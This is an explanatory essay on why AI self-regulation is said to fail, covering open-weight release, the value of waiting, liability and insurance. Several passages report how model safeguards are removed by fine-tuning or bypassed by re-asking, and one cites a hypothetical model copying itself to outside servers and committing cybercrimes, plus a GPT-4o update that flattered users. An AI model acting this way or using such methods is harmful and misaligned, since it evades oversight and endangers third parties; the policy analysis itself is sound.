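# Why irreversibility, global spillover, concentrated compute and opaque models are said to weaken AI self-regulation

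## What is self-regulation, and what does it need in order to work?

Self-regulation is an arrangement in which companies, alone or as an industry, set, monitor and enforce their own safety rules without being legally required to. Graham and Woods (2005), in *Making corporate self-regulation effective in developing countries*, apply the term to any attempt by corporations to constrain their own conduct with rules, without direct coercion from states. The practice is common. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, cited a count of at least 500 such arrangements in Australia, in fields from advertising to stock exchanges.

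The companies that build the most advanced AI systems work largely under rules they set themselves. Critics argue that self-regulation suits AI badly for four reasons. A company cannot recall a model once copies are in circulation. The harm a model does can cross borders. A few firms control the chips, data and skilled staff needed to build one. Nobody, including the developer, can fully explain how a model produces an answer.

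### Models, weights, compute and externalities

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Developers train one by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program and adjusting billions of its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Many companies therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a chatbot or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

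Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run models. It also means the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Lawmakers have used that amount as a rough marker of which models deserve attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a US executive order of 2023 required reports on models above 10<sup>26</sup>. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three regimes, of which only the European one is in force as law; the US government has revoked its order, and the British code has no statutory basis. Ansari adds that a model's capability increasingly depends on how much calculation it does while answering, which none of these thresholds counts.

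An externality is a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the one who makes it. In the textbook example, a factory owner saves money by dumping waste into a river, and fishermen downstream lose their catch. The owner has little reason to stop because he does not pay for the lost fish. Similarly, if a company releases a carelessly built AI model and somebody uses it to attack a hospital or bank, the cost may fall on the victim rather than the company.

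### From a company policy to a government licence

Self-regulation ranges from policies that a single firm writes for itself to arrangements close to government regulation. In AI, the lightest form is usually a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The firm drafts the policy, decides whether it has complied, and can rewrite it.

An industry code binds several firms to common rules, usually through a trade association. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a much-studied example. AI companies have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and have made joint promises to governments, most recently in the White House Accord that six US companies signed on 29 September 2026.

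Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body still writes and enforces the rules, but a government agency can approve, change or override them. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation, regulates American stockbrokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. Under direct regulation, public officials write and enforce the rules. The strictest form is licensing, which requires a firm to get permission before it acts, as drug makers and airlines must.

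Few real schemes sit at one point on this range. A voluntary code can still depend on the state, and often works because its members fear what a legislature will do if it fails. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the management scholar Andrew King observes that effective programmes discipline their members with the threat of government regulation or the power of campaigning organisations.

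### What companies do well

Gunningham reports that advocates of self-regulation argue that practitioners know their industry in detail, so the standards they set should be more practicable and their policing more effective. Advocates also expect self-regulation to be faster, more flexible and cheaper, and they point out that an ethical code can set a higher standard than the law. These advantages seem larger in AI than in most industries, because techniques change within months and many of the people who understand them best work for AI companies.

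Critics answer that the standards are usually weak, enforcement is ineffective, and punishment is secret and mild. Some see self-regulation as a way of keeping government out. Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry self-regulation*, took a middle position. They argued that self-regulation can be effective and efficient "at least in some contexts", and that mainstream regulatory theorists had dismissed it too early. They also examined external pressure on an industry and the roles of the state and third parties, so even this sympathetic account considers much more than firms' goodwill. The question for AI is whether it is one of the contexts in which self-regulation can work.

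### Four conditions

Research on self-regulation has dealt mostly with pollution, consumer goods and finance. The terminology varies, but four requirements can be drawn from this work.

Self-regulation needs mistakes to be small enough to correct. In the Australian Treasury's *Industry environ. and market circumstances*, an Australian government taskforce concluded that self-regulation works best where problems are clearly defined and carry no high risk of serious or widespread harm. The taskforce also quoted a stricter government checklist, which recommends considering self-regulation only where its failure would have little consequence. Neither text mentions reversibility directly, but their criteria are closely related to it. A company can write and amend a code quickly, and the first version will contain errors. If an error leads to a batch of mislabelled food, the industry can withdraw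 the food and correct the code. This flexibility is worth far less where the first serious error does irreversible damage.

Self-regulation also requires that the people who make decisions bear the consequences of bad ones. Gunningham thought that industry interest and public interest coincide closely enough for self-regulation in only a "small minority of cases". Large chemical manufacturers seemed like a possible example, because the public notices a chemical disaster, can easily trace it to one plant, and blames the owner. Even there, Gunningham identified the gap between environmental protection and private profit, especially short-term profit, as the largest obstacle.

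Outsiders also need to be able to tell who complies. King and Lenox (2000) explain why in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Without a shared code, companies respond to public pressure in slightly different ways, which helps campaigners, customers and officials identify the careless ones. Once every company has signed the same code, they look alike, and the code acts as a "smoke screen". King and Lenox liken this to the "market for lemons", an economic model of trade in used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of sound cars stop selling. Similarly, a firm that spends heavily on safety earns no more credit than one that merely signed, so it has less reason to keep spending.

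Finally, somebody must be able to punish firms that break the rules. King and Lenox argue that without penalties, careless firms may join a code to hide a poor record, which economists call adverse selection. Firms already in the code may appear to follow it without making the effort, which is moral hazard. A trade association can do little about either, in part because antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors, limits the penalties it can impose. The Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports that King later compared several programmes and found that self-regulation needs credible sanctions, sophisticated stakeholders, open information and third-party verification.

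Scholars disagree about this last condition. Some hold that formal penalties matter less than the habits an association creates as executives meet, learn good practices from one another, come to share norms, and feel embarrassed when their peers see them lagging. King and Lenox tested the two views against ten years of US emissions data and found no evidence that members of the chemical industry's code improved faster than non-members. One programme in one industry cannot settle the dispute, but the result puts the burden of proof on those who expect shame and example to be enough.

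### How the four features of AI meet the four conditions

Those who oppose relying on self-regulation in AI argue that irreversibility, global spillover, concentrated compute and opaque models each break a condition that self-regulation needs in order to work.

| Feature of advanced AI | Condition it is said to break | How |
|---|---|---|
| A released model cannot be recalled | Mistakes can be corrected | Once copies of the weights circulate, the developer can neither withdraw nor repair them |
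| Harm crosses borders | Those who decide bear the cost of error | Victims may live in another country, buy nothing from the developer and have no practical way to sue |
| A few firms control compute, data and talent | Somebody can punish those who break the rules | Customers, researchers and governments depend on the firms they would have to discipline |
| Nobody can fully read a model's internals | Outsiders can see who complies | An inspector cannot confirm by looking inside a model that it is safe, and neither can its developer |

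This pairing is an interpretation of the literature, not one author's scheme. It connects general research on self-regulation to separate arguments about AI, and some of the connections are looser than others.

The row on concentration is the loosest, because having few firms can also help. A UK Government report, *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation*, finds that peer pressure is likely to bring firms into a scheme when their industry is small, fairly uniform and closely connected, as frontier AI broadly is. A consumers' association told the Australian Treasury taskforce that self-regulation works well with a small number of large players. But the taskforce's own consultant warned that when a very small number of firms dominate a market, they are more likely to use common rules to reduce competition among themselves. A handful of AI companies might therefore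 police one another more easily than a scattered industry could, but outsiders might find it harder to police them.

There is also a counterargument to the row on borders. A government's authority mostly stops at its border, while a large company can apply one rule in every country where it operates. King, who is critical of weak codes, still holds that ["firms can regulate where nations cannot"](S7).

 

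### The 2023 statement of the argument

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) is the best-known early statement of the overall case. It defines frontier models as highly capable models that could threaten public safety, for example by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. It then describes three problems that make such models hard to govern.

The unexpected capabilities problem is that a dangerous skill can appear without anyone planning or noticing it. Average performance tends to rise smoothly as developers add compute and data, but some skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have emerged quite suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers dispute this pattern. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform. Its abilities can also grow after release, when users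 train it on specialised data, connect it to tools such as a search engine, or find that asking it to reason step by step improves its answers.

The deployment safety problem concerns models already in use. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. Misuse is also hard to recognize without context, because an honest advertiser and a propagandist can use the same persuasive paragraph, and the developer often cannot tell which of them it is for.

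The proliferation problem is that capabilities spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create and far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. A capability can spread when a developer publishes the weights, a competitor reproduces the result, or a thief copies the files. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several public websites. Reproduction can be slower. An open equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took about two years.

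The three problems make one another worse. A developer may release a model without knowing it has a dangerous skill, and by the time somebody discovers it, criminals or hostile governments may have copies. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that self-regulation is "an important first step", since it builds expertise and organisations that later rules can draw on, but that it will probably not be enough alone. They want governments to help create safety standards, to see how companies develop models, and to enforce compliance, possibly through licences. They also warn that premature rules could lock in immature practices, burden safety research and strengthen the companies that already lead.

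The paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Cohere For AI, although according to a note, authorship does not mean that the individuals or their employers endorse every claim. People who work in an industry deserve some extra credence when they say its own promises will not be enough. But established companies can profit from licensing rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford, so it is not clear that staff who support regulation are speaking against their employers' interests.

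### Why companies might not do the job themselves

Unexpected skills, evasion of safeguards and leaked weights would be problems for any organisation in charge of a frontier model, so they do not explain why a company would handle them worse than a government would. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on incentives. Schuett was also an author of the 2023 paper, so the two papers develop the same line of thought and are not independent support for it.

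Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities, train them on human feedback and publish safety policies, but they argue that developers' incentives only partly match the public interest. Without regulation, they expect market incentives to lead companies to underinvest in safety, and a company that believes the winner of a race will take everything may give up safety for speed. The research they cite on racing is largely theoretical, so it shows how underinvestment could arise but not how much there is.

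Externalities make the mismatch worse, because part of the cost of an accident or a misused model falls on people outside the company. Schuett and colleagues note that the total cost might exceed what the developer could pay in compensation. The prospect of lawsuits normally gives a firm a reason to take care, but that reason weakens once the possible damage is larger than everything the firm owns. Schuett and colleagues conclude that government must either reduce the cost to society or make developers bear it.

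They also argue on democratic grounds that if frontier models are likely to transform society, elected governments ought to have a say in how companies develop and deploy them. This is a claim of political principle, so companies' safety records can neither prove nor refute it. It would hold even if every company behaved impeccably, because good conduct does not give a company a public mandate.

Schuett and colleagues still assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and information. They therefore recommend that governments begin with broad legal principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure. Governments would closely supervise how companies meet these principles, and would write more specific rules as understanding improves. Companies would continue to devise most of the safety measures, and regulators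 and other outsiders would judge whether those measures were adequate.

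## Why does it matter that a released model cannot be recalled?

A company or regulator has to finish judging a frontier model's safeguards before the company publishes the weights, because nobody can take the model back afterwards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which deters many casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere.

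### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a model only on its own computers handles every request, so it can screen requests and answers, look for patterns of abuse, ban users, and replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, and went back to the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A few months later it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which has since been downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face. If that model had turned out to have the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version, but every existing copy would have kept the fault.

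Publishing the weights also makes safeguards easy to remove. A company can supply a filter with the model, but users can leave it switched off. Refusals are built into the model itself, but a little further training, called fine-tuning, can remove them. Even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens safeguards by accident, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes some of the most capable open-weight models.

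Removing a model's safeguards takes some skill, but most users don't need that skill because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can do it and post the result for ordinary users to download. They add that the largest models require expertise and expensive hardware, so for now the risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Those requirements may not limit access for long. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

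Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

A closed model also cannot be recalled once its weights are stolen, and closed models are on average more capable than open ones. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025. However, they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and they expect some of the remedies, such as securing hardware supply chains, to take years.

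### How widely models have spread

The most popular open-weight models are the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had passed three billion downloads in six months, but CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives three billion as the cumulative total across all platforms. On Hugging Face, Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads from January to mid-August 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

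Download counts are a poor measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that bots and automated software tests download the same model repeatedly, while an organisation that downloads it once may run it for many people. The exact number hardly matters for recall, because one surviving copy is enough to prevent it.

Users also alter the models. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen on its site, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. Alibaba counts more than 300,000. Much of this work is presumably ordinary, such as teaching a model a neglected language or preparing it for legal drafting.

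Some people deliberately remove the safeguards from released models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face and used an AI model, GPT-5, to sort 17,727 candidate repositories, the pages that hold a model's files. It linked 12,360 of them to the removal of safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original altered models, 8,164 held compressed copies, which need less memory to run, and the rest held merged models or malicious training data. Several repositories may contain the same weights, so the number of distinct altered models is smaller. Compressed copies outnumber originals by more than two to one, so deleting an original would often achieve little. The paper also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, so a person can now get one without knowing how to make it.

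How much this matters depends on what the models can do, and the best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that the leading open-weight models did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models four to seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. Its most recent estimate for overall ability, from May, is four months. CAISI, a US government testing body, judged that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about level with a closed model from December 2025 overall and with one from February 2026 on hacking.

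These estimates all fall between four and seven months, though they differ on whether open models lag further in hacking or in general ability. The lag may widen again. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, better at offensive hacking than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models.

### Why trial and error stops working

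A voluntary code improves as companies find and correct its mistakes, much as OpenAI corrected its update to GPT-4o. A company that has published a model's weights finds fewer mistakes because it cannot see what people do with their copies. When it does learn of a failure, a tighter rule protects people only from its next model. An industry body could still fine or expel a careless member, but only after the harm had become permanent.

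Licences do little to control a model once its weights are public. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users put Meta's open-weight models to military use, which Meta's licence prohibited. They also note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In most industries, careful firms can put pressure on a careless one and limit the damage while it improves. With open weights, a single careless release makes a capability permanently available, even if every other company is careful.

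Companies could respond by voluntarily doing more of their checking before release. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and that they test the most dangerous version a skilled attacker could make from the weights. Encouragingly, a company that publishes frontier weights helped write this advice. Practice was much weaker when Casper and colleagues reviewed it. They knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of trying to fine-tune it for harm before release. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that a joint promise, the voluntary White House framework for reviewing frontier models' hacking abilities, also did not yet cover open models.

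### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, shows how irreversibility should affect a decision. It considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. The planner can build later but cannot restore the wilderness after building. If the planner expects to learn more in the meantime, waiting has an extra benefit, called quasi-option value, that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits misses. This benefit exists even for a planner who is indifferent to risk and cares only about average results. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

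An invented example shows how this applies to AI. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a safe model earns 10 in each of two periods. Releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 150 if the release is irreversible, or 30 if the company can withdraw the model. If the company waits one period before deciding, it learns whether the model is safe. It can then release a safe model for the remaining period or shelve a dangerous one.

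| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, irreversibly | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 | 3 |
| Wait one period, then release if safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Release now, with the option to withdraw | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 | 15 |

An irreversible release is worth 3 on average, so a company that checked only that this average was positive would go ahead, though it would do better to wait. If the company can withdraw the model, however, waiting forgoes 6. The odds and earnings are the same in both cases, and the right decision differs only because the company can withdraw the model in one of them.

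The same reasoning applies to any probability *p* that the model is dangerous. Waiting sacrifices the first period's earnings if the model is safe, an expected cost of 10 × (1 − *p*), and avoids an expected loss of 150 × *p*. The avoided loss is larger than the cost when *p* exceeds 6.25%, so the company should wait above that level. If it can withdraw the model, waiting avoids an expected loss of only 30 × *p*, and the company should wait only when *p* exceeds 25%. These thresholds are based on the whole loss, whoever suffers it. A company that expects to pay only part of the 150 has less reason to wait.

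The most doubtful assumption is that waiting reveals whether the model is dangerous. Suppose the company spends the first period on tests that never flag a safe model as dangerous but miss some dangerous ones. Waiting then beats immediate release only if the tests catch more than 60% of dangerous models. It is hard to know whether real tests are that good. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang also reports that, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

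A company can learn more by serving a model from its own computers before it publishes the weights. In the example this would capture the full 15, because the company earns money while it learns and loses only 30 if the model proves dangerous. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, a wider group then gained access through Z.AI's own service, and the company published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Such a trial has limits, because people who use a served model face safeguards that they could remove from a downloaded one. Z.AI's caution also did not make GLM-5.3 harmless. In October Epoch AI found that the model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

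Waiting also gives other people time to prepare, a benefit the example leaves out. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can use the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic created such a window in April 2026 when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. A model that is too dangerous to publish today might therefore be acceptable next year, even if nobody learns anything new about the model.

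### How much risk one release adds

People who favour open release often reply that the example compares a release with a world in which the capability does not exist. If similar models are already circulating, or a search engine offers the same help, one more model changes little. They therefore focus on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. If 120 of the 150 in losses would occur anyway, the release adds only 30, and the company should go ahead at once even though it can never withdraw the model.

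Zhang reports that in OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's closed frontier models on questions about practical biology and troubleshooting. Other open-weight models, from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well, so a malicious user already had comparable help and the release added little risk. But the existing risk may already have been too high, since the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add some new biological capability.

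Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound into a large one, even if each release looks acceptable at the time. Every published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. If each release raised the risk of a disaster by 5% over the previous level, fifteen releases would slightly more than double it. This is especially awkward for self-regulation because each company assesses its own release and nobody is responsible for the total. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, but a company that did so and held back would bear the disadvantage alone.

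The choice of baseline can also mislead. A closed model may have a dangerous skill that its developer blocks with filters and bans. If another company treats that skill as already available, it will underestimate what its own open-weight model would add. Tse and colleagues include closed models in the comparison but observe that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with any baseline.

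The marginal-risk reply seems right for the great majority of open-weight models, which offer nothing dangerous that people could not already get. It is much weaker for the few that are more capable than any earlier open-weight model. With a lag of four to seven months, companies release such models several times a year.

### Safeguards that survive tampering

A release would be less worrying if the model's safeguards withstood attackers. Researchers have tried training finished models to resist alteration, with poor results so far. Those who develop a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples or more. But Casper and colleagues write that when other teams attack these defences, even the best fail within several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and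 fluency. Some methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge only hide it. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored it.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding defences after training. An attacker then has to train the model on the subject from scratch, which takes more work than undoing its training to refuse. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this kind of filtering was ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added later. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

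Filtering training data appears to work for whole fields of science, such as the biology relevant to weapons, and much less well for simple tendencies such as rudeness. It had little effect when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss. Hacking knowledge is particularly hard to filter because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Users can also give a filtered model the missing information. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a model with no knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them once researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers.

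It is unclear whether any of this would stop a serious attacker. A model might resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues estimate that running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but nobody has established how big.

Several leading open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past the refusals by asking again. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without resistance. Better techniques would change this only if companies chose to adopt them, and under self-regulation no one can require them to.

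### What openness offers and what withholding costs

Releasing a model's weights makes it easier for outsiders to tell which companies keep their promises, because they can examine the model without the developer's permission. They can check the developer's claims, imitate real attackers, and study the model's internal workings, which a chatbot or programming interface mostly hides. DeepSeek's R1, for example, gave independent safety researchers a near-frontier model to study. But if a researcher finds a flaw, neither the researcher nor the developer can repair the copies already in use. The developer can only release a new version and hope that users install it.

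Open-weight models also benefit the public in other ways. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers and businesses that cannot afford to train a frontier model can adapt one. AISI mentions that irreversibility itself can help users, because the provider cannot change or discontinue a model they have come to rely on. Open models can also be very cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

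Low prices help attackers as well as defenders, and people disagree about which side gains more. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a 2026 breach. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more, according to the article. A critic quoted in the same article thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a criminal gang can.

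Withholding a model can also have lasting effects. If only a few companies have the best models, customers build their businesses around those models and potential rivals give up, so the market may stay concentrated after the reason for caution has passed. A software flaw that defenders could have found with an open model may remain until a criminal finds it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this kind of objection to precaution in general in *Laws of Fear* (2005). The strong version of the precautionary principle tells governments to restrict an activity until somebody has shown that it is safe. Sunstein argues that this version gives no guidance because restrictions create risks too. Lengthy testing of a new medicine protects some patients from side effects, but others die before they can get it. The principle seems to recommend caution only when people overlook one set of risks.

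In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein accepts that paying to keep an option open is sometimes worthwhile, as Arrow and Fisher had shown. But he denies that irreversibility settles the matter, because every death is irreversible and so is much of the spending that governments require for prevention. A decision-maker still has to consider how large and how likely the loss is, and what would be lost by waiting.

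Sunstein's criticism is a good reason to reject a rule that companies must never publish weights. It is a weaker objection to the argument from the value of waiting, which already counts the losses from delay. In the example, waiting is worth 9 and irreversible release 3, so waiting would still be the better choice if it did lasting harm of its own worth less than 6. Some effects of waiting may be permanent, but a company can stop waiting whenever it likes. As Tse and colleagues note, it can release a closed model later but cannot recall one it has already released.

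The greater difficulty is that nobody knows the real numbers. With the payoffs in the example, a company should release a model that has a 5% chance of being dangerous and hold back one that has an 8% chance. Tests that cannot show a model is safe are unlikely to distinguish between these two risks. Under self-regulation, the company that would profit from the release decides which estimate to believe.

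## What happens when the harm falls on people outside the company and the country?

A company that estimated the risk of a release perfectly could still release too early, because it would not pay for all the harm. In the example above, a dangerous model causes a loss of 150 if the release is irreversible. Suppose the company has only 50 in assets. If its victims sue, it pays them 50 and goes bankrupt, and they bear the other 100. To the company, immediate release is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13 and waiting is worth 9, so it releases. To society as a whole, which bears the full 150, immediate release is worth 3 and waiting is still worth 9.

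The company would wait only if it expected to bear more than 90 of the 150. Even careful managers who agreed with everybody else about the odds and the size of the disaster could do better by releasing.

Outsiders also benefit, however, and a company rarely collects the full value of what it sells. If other people gained 10 in each period on top of the company's 10, immediate release would be worth 21 to society and waiting 18, so the company would be right to go ahead. The externality argument that companies release models too early therefore applies only to models whose possible harm to outsiders is large compared with what outsiders gain from having them sooner.

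In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. Customers can take their business elsewhere, so companies have a commercial reason to stop models from inventing facts, which puts off buyers such as banks. Third parties have no business to withdraw, so market pressure does little to prevent accidents that hurt them. Trout's example is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Trout thinks AI companies neglect accidents of this kind most.

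### What lawsuits can and cannot do

The usual remedy for this kind of externality is to let victims sue. This works poorly against a judgment-proof company, which has too few assets to pay for the full harm it causes. Trout cites strong evidence from studies of environmental damage, including one of drilling companies, that judgment-proof companies take too little care.

Trout tests whether AI companies are judgment-proof by asking if they could pay $20 billion in damages. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Damages that large would plausibly have bankrupted smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere, and Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. These assessments rest on the companies' finances in 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. Investors have valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars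 since its stock-market listing in November 2026, so paying $20 billion would be unlikely to bankrupt it now.

Trout now concludes that judgment-proofness is not the main thing distorting AI companies' incentives, after giving it much more weight in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). But the $20 billion figure is roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, not Trout's estimate of what an AI disaster would cost. The original argument applies more strongly to larger disasters. A pandemic that somebody started with a model's help, for example, could cost trillions, which no AI company could pay.

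Lawsuits may also influence companies less than the theory assumes, even when the companies can pay. In the standard model, a company cares only about the money it has now. Trout suspects that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would not behave very differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. People who believe they are building the most important technology in history have concerns besides money.

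Victims usually have to show that the company was negligent, and voluntary standards can have some legal force in deciding that. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that American courts could use a voluntary framework for managing AI risk as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do. Courts can also demand more than an industry's usual practice. In a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver, the court found the owner at fault even though most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at risk.

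This helps the case for self-regulation, because a court may still take into account a promise that no regulator enforces. However, Trout notes that in practice negligence often depends on whether a company followed its industry's best practices. An industry that writes its own standards can then limit its liability by keeping them low. The tugboat case shows that a court may reject a low industry standard, but a judge will find it harder to decide how much testing a frontier model needs than to work out what a radio costs.

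### What insurance can repair

Compulsory insurance can make a company take into account losses it could not pay. Suppose the law required the company in the example to insure against the 100 in losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. An insurer that knew the model had a 10% chance of being dangerous would charge at least 10, its average payout. Immediate release would then be worth 13 − 10, or 3, to the company, the same as its value to society, and the company would wait. The company pays the premium before anything goes wrong, so it cannot avoid the cost by going bankrupt later.

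The insurer has to price the risk correctly, though. If it put the chance of danger at 3% and charged 3, immediate release would be worth 10 to the company, so the company would go ahead. The law also has to make the company buy the policy, since a judgment-proof company gains nothing by insuring against losses it would never have to pay.

Nuclear power is the usual model for such a scheme. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made American nuclear operators liable for radiation accidents up to a cap, which Kierans and colleagues describe as the maximum insurance available to the industry. In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes a similar system for AI events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and exclusive, so only the developer would pay. It would also be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance up to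 the cap.

Bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, so a liability cap set well above the company's assets, with insurance to match, puts more money at stake than unlimited liability would. Trout also argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk, because caution would have slowed them down. An insurer that charges extra for uncertainty makes it more expensive for these developers to act on their optimism.

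Insurers can do more than set prices. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers damage to third parties, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each operator's premium based on the results. Trout expects AI insurers to do the same, and also to fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, because they would have to pool their money to offer so much cover and would not compete with one another.

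The nuclear precedent also bears on misuse. Kierans and colleagues point out that a nuclear operator that failed to take adequate security measures remains liable for harm that other people cause. If courts or legislators applied the same principle to AI, a company that failed to secure its model weights adequately would be liable for harm caused by someone who stole them.

Nearly all insurance policies currently exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, according to Trout. These exclusions rule out cover for many of the disasters people fear most from AI, and might also rule it out for an attack by hackers working for a government. Insurers have tended to withdraw from new catastrophic risks until the state pushed them back in, as with nuclear power in its early days and terrorism after 2001. Trout finds that insurers price recognised dangers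 fairly well even with little data, but that a danger nobody foresaw can ruin them.

Large technology companies could also get around a badly drafted requirement by insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout therefore wants a law that rules this out, covers only catastrophic risks, and encourages developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. For losses too large for any private insurer to cover, Trout suggests that the government charge developers a risk-based premium, which would work much like a tax.

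Trout works for a company that insures AI, so the analysis's favorable view of insurance is unsurprising, although the company did not fund the research. But the 2024 paper states that liability and insurance cannot fully replace regulation, and both papers' proposals depend on legislators making the insurance compulsory. The papers describe a way for government to use private companies, so they give little support to relying on companies' promises alone.

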